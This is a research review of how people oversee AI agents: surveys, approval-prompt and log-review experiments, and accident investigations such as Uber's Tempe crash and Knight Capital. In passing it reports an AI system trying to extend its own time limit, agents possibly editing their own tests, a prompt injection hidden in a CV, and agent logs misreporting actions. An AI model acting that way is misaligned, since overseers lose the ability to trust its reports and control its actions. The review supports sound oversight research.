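Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. A plan is much shorter than the code, and developers had often put effort into writing it with the agent. But a plan doesn't include what the agent improvised after meeting an obstacle, as Sakana AI's system did when it tried to extend its own time limit.

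Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could ignore the code. But tests detect only the failures that someone thought to test for. A test that checks whether a booking form works won't reveal that the agent copied a password into a public file. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* also warns that agents may modify their own tests. Developers who rely on tests should at least check whether the agent has changed them.

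Another shortcut was to skim function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram the agent had drawn on request. Skimming can reveal a missing or unnecessary component, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong number in a function with a sensible name. An agent that has misunderstood the task may also repeat the misunderstanding in its summary.

Developers tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know. One shipped a feature in the programming language Go, which he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing two agents is better than asking one, but both may make the same mistake if the request leaves out an important detail.

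Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary when systems produce more than people can check. That seems right, but most of the shortcuts depend on material that the agent wrote or helped to write, so a developer who combines several may have less independent evidence than it seems.

### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh studied a team of biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory. The team was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory analyses in ways scientists would accept. Passi also co-wrote the study of the 17 developers, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

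The team ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined their outputs, logs and failures afterwards, without watching them continuously. This is weak evidence about how ordinary users monitor agents, because anyone who stepped in during a run would have spoiled the test. The fieldwork is more useful for showing which errors each kind of check can catch.

One task used recordings of fruit flies exposed to a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Its answers were within the permitted margin of error, so they would have passed a check of the output.

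When the team reviewed how the agent had reached its answers, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. In an invented example, five flies move at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres per second. The average is 14, so an agent that measured only the middle fly would get the right answer. The same method could be badly wrong with a different set of flies.

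*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to assess agents' actions in real time. The fly case supports the premise more than the conclusion, because the output hid the error but the team still found it after the run, before anyone had relied on the result. A careful review afterwards is enough for an analysis like this.

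Passi and Singh also describe a check that could work during a run. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "swing" (leg in the air) or "stance" (leg on the ground). The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

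Ryo can check the plot at a glance without following the agent's code, but he has to know how flies walk, and the plot can miss other errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. Ryo demonstrated the plot in a conversation, not while supervising a live run, so it is an example of a good live check but not evidence that the team used one.

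### Surveys with more people

More recent surveys suggest that live monitoring is common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, while only 20% said they logged or audited its actions.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about oversight. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

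| How respondents oversee agents | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The shares for interrupting and for little active monitoring add up to 109.4%, so at least ten people must have chosen both. They may monitor some tasks and not others, or interrupt without having watched closely. Either way, the 69.2% can't all routinely follow an agent's work. The phrase "when necessary" also makes the statement easy to agree with, since someone who has stopped an agent twice in a month can honestly choose it. The 57% in the other survey has the same weakness.

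The narrower questions are more informative because they cover attention to particular actions. Only about a quarter of respondents watched which files the agent read. Some interviewees said they stayed involved during the run, but others described habits like those of the developers from 2025. One usually let the agent run and then checked the output, because he cared mainly about the outcome. Another just hoped that the agent would do the right thing.

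The surveys' findings on logs also seem to conflict. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67% said that they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions to understand its work, compared with 20% who logged or audited actions in the other survey. Both figures could be right, because auditing suggests a more systematic review than scrolling through a run. However, 42.1% said that they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said that he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

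Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions more carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be because heavier users hear about more of these problems and see more approval prompts, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

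Neither survey is representative. Both recruited volunteers, partly through social media, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast or otherwise unusable. Both surveys also relied on people's own accounts. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers said they intended to do and what they did.

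### Watching developers at work

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, avoided some of this problem by observing 19 experienced developers as they used agents on their own projects. In each session, the developers coded for about 40 minutes and then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agent. The researchers compared these diagrams with an older framework by Thomas Sheridan, which has a stage for monitoring but none for waiting. They added a waiting stage because the developers treated waiting for an agent as distinct from monitoring it.

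The distinction matters for interpreting other studies, because a developer who stays at the desk during a run may be doing either. The developers in these sessions probably monitored more than usual, because they were sharing their screens and describing their thoughts aloud to a researcher, which makes it awkward to check email or step away.

Developers tend to want to oversee agents at particular points rather than continuously. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system for adjusting how much a coding agent does on its own, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

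### What organisations report

Most of these studies concern individual developers. The closest evidence about organisations is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reports 20 interview-based case studies and a survey of people responsible for 86 agents in regular or pilot use. The data date from April to November 2025 and cover fields including finance, healthcare and customer service.

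In the survey, 68% of the agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. This figure reflects how each organisation designed its process and doesn't show how closely anyone supervised the agent. A person who approves an insurance form after the agent's eighth step may not have seen any of the first seven.

The interviews suggest that many of the agents were designed so that nobody had to watch them continuously. Fifteen of the 20 could work without a user waiting for the answer, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. People often made the final check on the output. An organisation that runs agents in batches may have a dashboard that displays every run, but nobody has to open it until the batch is finished.

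To find out whether organisations use their monitoring tools, researchers would have to ask who opened a live view last week, for which runs, and what they did as a result. Counting the organisations that own such a tool would show only how many could watch their agents live, not whether anyone did or whether it changed the outcome.

### Do these accounts fit the usage records?

The 17 developers rarely monitored agents in real time. In Anthropic's records, however, experienced Claude Code users interrupted about 9% of turns, more than newer users did. The developers were also experienced, so we would expect them to be among the people who interrupted most.

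The interviews took place in summer 2025, before Anthropic's comparison began, and both the agents and people's habits may have changed in the meantime. Longer tasks can't explain much of the difference, though, because the typical turn in Anthropic's records was about as short as the small tasks the developers described.

The users and products also differed. Only four of the 17 developers listed Claude Code among their agents, and most worked at one company with its own tools and rules. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 79.2% used Claude Code, which may be one reason more of them reported watching.

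The same developer could also fit both findings. A developer who interrupts 9% of turns would do so about three times in a hypothetical day of 30 turns. They could truthfully tell an interviewer that they rarely monitor agents, and then report in a survey that they step in when needed.

Many of those interrupts could have come from developers responding to cues, including some that Anthropic attributed to a slow or hanging agent. A developer who hasn't been watching still adds an interrupt to the record by returning to stop a run that is taking too long, or by stopping an agent to rewrite the instructions and start again.

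Cues about time can't explain every intervention, however. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had requested (51%). A developer has to see some of the work to notice any of these during a run, though a quick look at the agent's first few steps could be enough.

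The most likely explanation is that many developers check intermittently. They look at the start of a run, do something else, and come back when the agent asks a question, finishes or takes too long. They would catch many misunderstandings this way but few sudden dangerous actions, and only 34% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Researchers could test this by comparing what developers say about watching with how soon they stop bad runs, according to their usage records.

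## Experiments on people overseeing AI agents

Developers who say they stop an agent's risky commands can count only the commands they noticed. In an experiment, researchers plant the risks themselves, so they also know which ones people missed.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic reported the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

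The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about 12% to 16%, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

These testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode, because they rarely caught what it missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that they had approved. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%.

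The comparison measures only how often dangerous commands were let through. A check that refused everything would score perfectly on that measure, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the study. It also doesn't say who wrote the dangerous commands. If Anthropic did, they may resemble the cases it built auto mode to catch. In a blog post on the results, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

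Anthropic had a stake in the result. It published the experiment in the article that announced auto mode as the default and promoted the longer unattended runs that auto mode allows.

The setting was also artificial. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and anyone who guessed the environment was disposable had little reason to refuse a command. Developers protecting their own work would probably check commands more closely. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for any particular workplace, although real users would have to do more than six times as well to match auto mode.

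A low catch rate makes prompts harder to justify. In the earlier deletion example, a prompt was worthwhile if at least one deletion in 1,200 was wrong, assuming the operator caught every wrong one. If the operator catches only 13.6% of them, at least one deletion in 163 must be wrong for the prompt to be worthwhile.

### What approval fatigue means

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed about the same throughout.

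Security researchers call this kind of decline approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 incident reports, also uses the idea to explain why people turn prompts off. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. According to the paper, they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands may be tired, as the word "fatigue" suggests, but they have also learned that commands are nearly always harmless. A break would cure the tiredness without changing that expectation. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, since their participants described clicking through familiar prompts.

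Anthropic's figures can't separate these causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Randomizing when the swap happened would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did so.

Fatigue within the session also explains little of the overall failure. If all the testers had kept to the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. Some may already have had the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, and a shorter session wouldn't fix that.

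Another experiment suggests that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

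Participants in one group decided on every action. In a second group, a model handled eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. Participants in a third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
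|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model passed on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who received fewer prompts did not answer them more carefully. In the second group, seven in ten prompts concerned an unrequested action, yet participants approved 46% of those. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them with a person's explicit approval.

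Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also recruited extra participants for the third group alone, which weakens the comparison. Participants saw at most 18 prompts, far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out approval fatigue, but it shows that people approve many unwanted actions even without fatigue.

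### What a prompt displays

Some prompts give even a careful person too little information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative prompts in 31 of its reports. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied dangers that come from an agent's earlier steps. In one scenario, a user wants to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

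The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
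| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising the same facts around their effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statements of effect were always correct in the experiment. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to detect violations in practice, it found 89.2% of them, so a reviewer would have received no warning about the rest.

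The better prompts took longer to answer. At the median speeds, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 32 minutes with the log. Few people who answer dozens of prompts a day are likely to accept the extra time, so detailed prompts make the most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed, but half the requests the volunteers saw were also unsafe, and people soon learn to be suspicious at that rate. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is much closer to ordinary use.

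### Finished code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when an agent hands over finished work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and returning to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some knew they were skipping checks and thought the task didn't warrant them. Others realised only when something went wrong, such as when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

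The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 programmers, who wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch. Each used a coding agent to produce six short Python functions in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one had a silent fault that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent before handing the work over.

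Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, or 39%. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. More experienced programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

Participants rarely knew when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left a silent fault unresolved, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

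In 65 of the 71 cases, people tried to check the work beyond running the required checks, but in 23 of those 65, they did nothing specific to the task. For instance, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code.

In one task, the function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not, even though it looks sensible. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault. They recognised the problem in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two faults by less targeted checking or by reading the code. In five cases they had the evidence but misread it, which is a failure at the fourth link of the chain from an available view to a changed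 outcome.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Those who caught it also had to fix it and test the repair, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have helped the others find it. The share of the task spent without typing is a better clue. It was 62% for successful participants and 43% for the others, perhaps because the successful ones spent more of their time reading or thinking.

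### How long a failure keeps people careful

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but a single success from the agent may have ended the effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between.

However, the 11 cases came from only six people, so a few who checked poorly could have produced the low figure. Participants also caught about 40% of silent faults, whether the faults came before or after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

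Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After the first round, the researchers told them how their three solutions had done, and the share of silent faults they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to start extra checks, but they chose better ones and interpreted the results more accurately. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions". A company could get a similar effect by planting harmless faults in agents' work and telling reviewers which ones they missed, though this experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last.

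### Why gaze was a poor guide

In the eye recordings, participants who resolved silent faults rested their eyes on fewer points per minute (147 against 167) and moved them in smaller jumps. At first, this pattern seemed to be a sign of careful review that software could use to warn people who were only skimming.

But some people's eyes move more than others', so the researchers looked at the 16 participants who had resolved one silent fault and missed the other. These people rested their eyes on about seven more points per minute in the task they got right than in the one they missed, the reverse of the overall pattern. The difference in the size or frequency of the jumps disappeared. After the researchers accounted for the length and order of the tasks, the link between gaze and success was too uncertain to rely on.

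Eye movements don't show what a person has understood, as with the radiologists who looked at the gorilla without noticing it. The eye-movement measures were also averaged over whole tasks, which could hide a short burst of careful reading. Heart and breathing data from the smartwatch didn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones either.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a slightly better indicator of whether they had caught the fault. The same 16 people rated themselves almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they caught it. But they gave the rating after the task, so finding the fault may have made them feel more thorough.

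### Easier logs and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review better when logs are easier to read. The study used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web. Its log lists each action with explanations and screenshots, and participants in a preliminary study found the log long and repetitive.

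The researchers gave 12 employees of a large technology company three shorter displays of finished runs. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the displays can be ranked only roughly.

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because the steps can look sensible even when the agent copied a price from the wrong page. But when a display left out the process, participants struggled to judge the result and went back to the full log.

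For the final study, the researchers made a new display that combined the checklist with the log and highlighted the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants from a large technology company each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Outcome | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
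| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in correct judgements is 37 out of 48 against 35. The time saving is larger but could also be due to chance. Of the three effects, only the rise in misplaced confidence has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The experiment is too small to establish that better displays do harm, but it shows that people can be faster and more confident without being more accurate.

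The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand to match the agent's log, even where the log was wrong, so a green tick could appear beside a requirement the agent had not met.

### When watching is optional

All these participants had to judge either a prompt or a finished task. The preliminary study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was closer to everyday use. Its 12 participants ran three tasks at once and could open a live view of the agent's browser whenever they wanted.

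Seven participants used the live view to check the agent's work. Eight said they would like to leave the agent running and come back later, largely because it was slow. One said that after missing something as it happened, "it's hard for me to go back".

One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. A question from the agent alerted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Even when asked for the residents' price, the agent did not reliably provide it.

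In another run, a participant added side dishes to a pizza order. According to the log, the cart held three items, but the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log. The participant could have caught the error by checking the cart, either during the run or afterwards, but not by reading the log more carefully.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined watching more directly in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. "Dark patterns" are website designs that manipulate people, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone on sites with these designs and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching recordings of its work, which they could pause, skip or allow to continue. Participants did not know that the study was about manipulation.

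The manipulation was avoided more often in supervised runs than when people worked alone for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. The average avoidance rate across the designs was about 72% for people working alone and 85% in supervised runs. For pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults, the rates were 33% and 80%.

Not all of this improvement came from watching. Operator was the best of the agents that the researchers had tested, and it may have avoided some traps by itself. Measuring the supervisors' contribution would require comparing supervised and unsupervised runs of the same tasks. Participants also avoided some traps without recognising them, because they ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

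Participants noticed less of the page when they supervised Operator. Some looked only at the product it had selected and overlooked manipulation elsewhere. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported not noticing manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone.

The live view was demanding too. It displayed Operator's plan beside its actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) also identified excessive communication as one of five obstacles when 31 people tried Operator and a similar agent called Manus. Tang's participants could pause a recording, whereas an agent may carry on while its user works out what just happened.

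People are much worse at noticing problems when they have no reason to expect them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 participants ordinary tasks to do with an agent, such as choosing the best candidate for a position. The researchers had secretly compromised the agent, for example by hiding instructions to it in a CV. Participants could check the source material, but the tasks didn't mention security.

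Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% were confident they could recognise risks from AI. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. The attacks were designed to deceive, so these figures probably understate how often people notice an agent's unintentional mistakes.

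Li and colleagues also tested warnings. Many of the warnings increased participants' trust in the agent, apparently because participants took them as a sign of openness. The effective warnings interrupted the work and made the problem easy to verify. This favours alerts over a live view, at least for problems the software can detect.

### A live view compared with a log

The experiments differ in what participants had to do and how often something was wrong.

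| Study | What participants did | How common the problems were | Share caught or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered prompts during a run | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Decided on every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Answered prompts during a run | 6 of 12 requests | 45% to 76% |
| Tang and colleagues | Watched recorded runs | Every task | About 85% |
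| Dissanayake and colleagues | Reviewed finished code | 2 silent faults in 6 tasks | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Reviewed finished runs | 2 of 3 answers | 39% to 65% |

The table doesn't establish that watching works better than reviewing, because the experiments differed in other ways. A hidden error in a refund calculation is harder to spot than an unwanted lounge pass. People also look harder when they expect problems, and the lowest rate comes from the only experiment in the table where problems were rare.

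None of these experiments gave some people a live view and others only the log of the same runs. Hossain and colleagues compared prompts with and without a log, but participants always decided before the action happened. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered a live view only in their preliminary study, which used different tasks from their later studies.

The closest comparison is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which checks during a run saved time compared with a single check at the end. They chose the single check as their baseline because it was the most common arrangement in existing agents. But the agent stopped and asked for each check during the run, so participants never had to decide whether to watch.

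*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for experiments that vary the timing and content of checkpoints, then measure how well people detect errors and how burdensome the interruptions are. It also distinguishes between controls that a company has documented, controls that someone has observed in action, and controls that change the outcome.

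## Investigations of accidents, breaches and agent incidents

Accident investigators start with the damage and work backwards through recordings, logs and interviews. They can often establish which step failed between a view being available and someone using it to change the outcome, including in cases where someone's whole job was to watch.

### A test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

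The software tracked Herzberg until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it detected that a collision was imminent, ordinary braking could no longer prevent it. The NTSB explains that Uber had designed the system not to brake in such an emergency and relied on the driver to intervene.

A camera inside the car recorded where the test driver looked. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and the last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five, TTNews reported from the NTSB's public meeting. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Investigators estimated that an alert driver would have had two to four seconds to notice and avoid Herzberg, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*.

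The driver looked down 23 times in three minutes, and so looked back up about once every eight seconds. One five-second gap covered nearly all the time in which the driver could have acted. Looking up that often might be enough to monitor a slowly moving dial, but when a hazard develops this fast, the longest gap between looks matters more than the average.

The driver told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and had not used either of her phones until after the crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The video showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and the NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Without the video, investigators would have had much less reason to doubt her account.

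Uber could have used the same camera to check on its drivers after their shifts, but it rarely did. It had also stopped sending a second employee in each car. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of the driver as a contributing factor in the crash. If she had behaved the same way on earlier trips, a manager could have noticed from a few minutes of video. Uber might then have retrained or replaced her before the crash, although reviewing recordings could not have substituted for an attentive driver that night.

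### Live data from the Macondo well

People on land could see live pressure and flow readings from the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, but none of them had the job of watching them. The well blew out on 20 April 2010, and the explosion on the rig killed 11 workers. Staff at BP, its contractor Halliburton and its partner Anadarko could open the readings on their office computers, but investigators found no sign that anyone on land was watching for a blowout when it began.

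The warning signs lasted long enough for occasional checks to catch them. The crew stopped the pumps at about 9:08 pm, and over the next six minutes drill pipe pressure rose by about 250 pounds per square inch when it should have held steady. The first explosion came at about 9:49. Someone checking the readings every 14 minutes, the best interval in the earlier example of an unreliable agent, would have had at least two chances to notice.

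It is much less certain that people watching from land would have understood what they saw. The crew on the rig had the same readings and kept working. Earlier that evening they had tested whether the cement was keeping oil and gas out of the well, and had explained away a pressure reading that indicated it wasn't. About an hour before the explosion, BP's supervisor on the rig discussed the test by phone with a BP engineer in Houston, who also had access to the live data, but neither stopped the work. A person watching from land would have fixed the second link in the chain, but the fourth link failed even though people already had the information.

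The national commission that investigated the disaster called for automatic alarms rather than more screen-watching. Drilling staff already sat in front of displays for 12 hours at a time, and the commission wrote that it was no longer acceptable to depend on "the right person to be looking at the right data at the right time".

Since 29 April 2019, BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, has required real-time monitoring for drilling from floating rigs and for wells with very high pressure and temperature, according to Nix's *Securing BSEE real-time monitoring for offshore oil & gas operations* (2019). Operators write their own monitoring plans and give BSEE the data on request, according to BSEE's *Real-Time Monitoring (RTM)*.

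In 2016, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, studied remote monitoring of offshore oil and gas operations. Its report, *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, found that companies varied widely in how they used remote monitoring and had no standard practice. The committee considered it the best available technology only where the risk of a particular well justified it. Each company has considerable freedom to decide who looks at the data and when, as under the EU's AI Act.

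### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

At the trading firm Knight Capital, warnings that something was wrong came by email, so employees did not have to open a display to see them. In 2012, Knight installed new software on the computers that routed orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and left obsolete code on it. On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that named the router and identified an error. The first went out at about 8:00 am, an hour and a half before the market opened.

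Nobody acted on the emails. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had not designed them as system alerts, though they gave it an opportunity to fix the problem before trading began. Employees generally did not review such messages when they arrived, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. The emails were more like a log than an alert, since a message can count as an alert only if its recipients know they are supposed to respond.

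Knight placed millions of unintended trades in the 45 minutes after the market opened, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Senior employees at Knight saw unwanted positions building up soon after the market opened. But the firm's monitoring display produced no automatic alerts, lagged when trading was heavy, and didn't show the firm's trading limits, so viewers had to know them already. According to Quimbee's legal case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight also hadn't linked the display to order entry, so exceeding a limit didn't stop the trading.

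Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the obsolete code there and made the problem worse. People had noticed the failure but did not know which intervention would work. Losses were mounting so fast that they needed a way to stop all orders before diagnosing the fault.

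### Intrusions recorded in the victim's own logs

In 2010, Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that 86% of victims had evidence of the breach in their logs, but outsiders had discovered 61% of the breaches. Many victims therefore had evidence of the breach in their own logs but learned about it from someone else.

The security firm Mandiant has published similar figures for its own investigations for more than a decade. Its latest report, *M-Trends 2026*, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

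| Year investigated | Median time before discovery | Victims who found the intrusion themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 6% |
| 2015 | 146 days | 47% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% |

Fixed Intel, a security news site, attributes the slight rise in 2025 to intrusions that went unnoticed for one to six months. It blames spies and North Korean IT workers who take great care to avoid detection.

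The median time to discover an intrusion fell by more than 90% between 2015 and 2023, but the share of victims who found the intrusion themselves hardly changed. Some of the fall probably came from criminals who announced themselves, since a ransom note sent after five days lowers the median even if nobody at the company has read a log. In 2025, 14% of victims heard about the intrusion from the attackers and 34% from another outside party. In ransomware cases, where attackers demand payment, the attackers were the source 44% of the time, according to Mandiant.

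According to longform.social, victims who found an intrusion themselves did so after a median of nine days, compared with 25 days when an outside party told them. Internal detection may well be faster, but the kinds of intrusion also differ. Companies notice clumsy attackers more easily, and those attackers might have been discovered quickly anyway.

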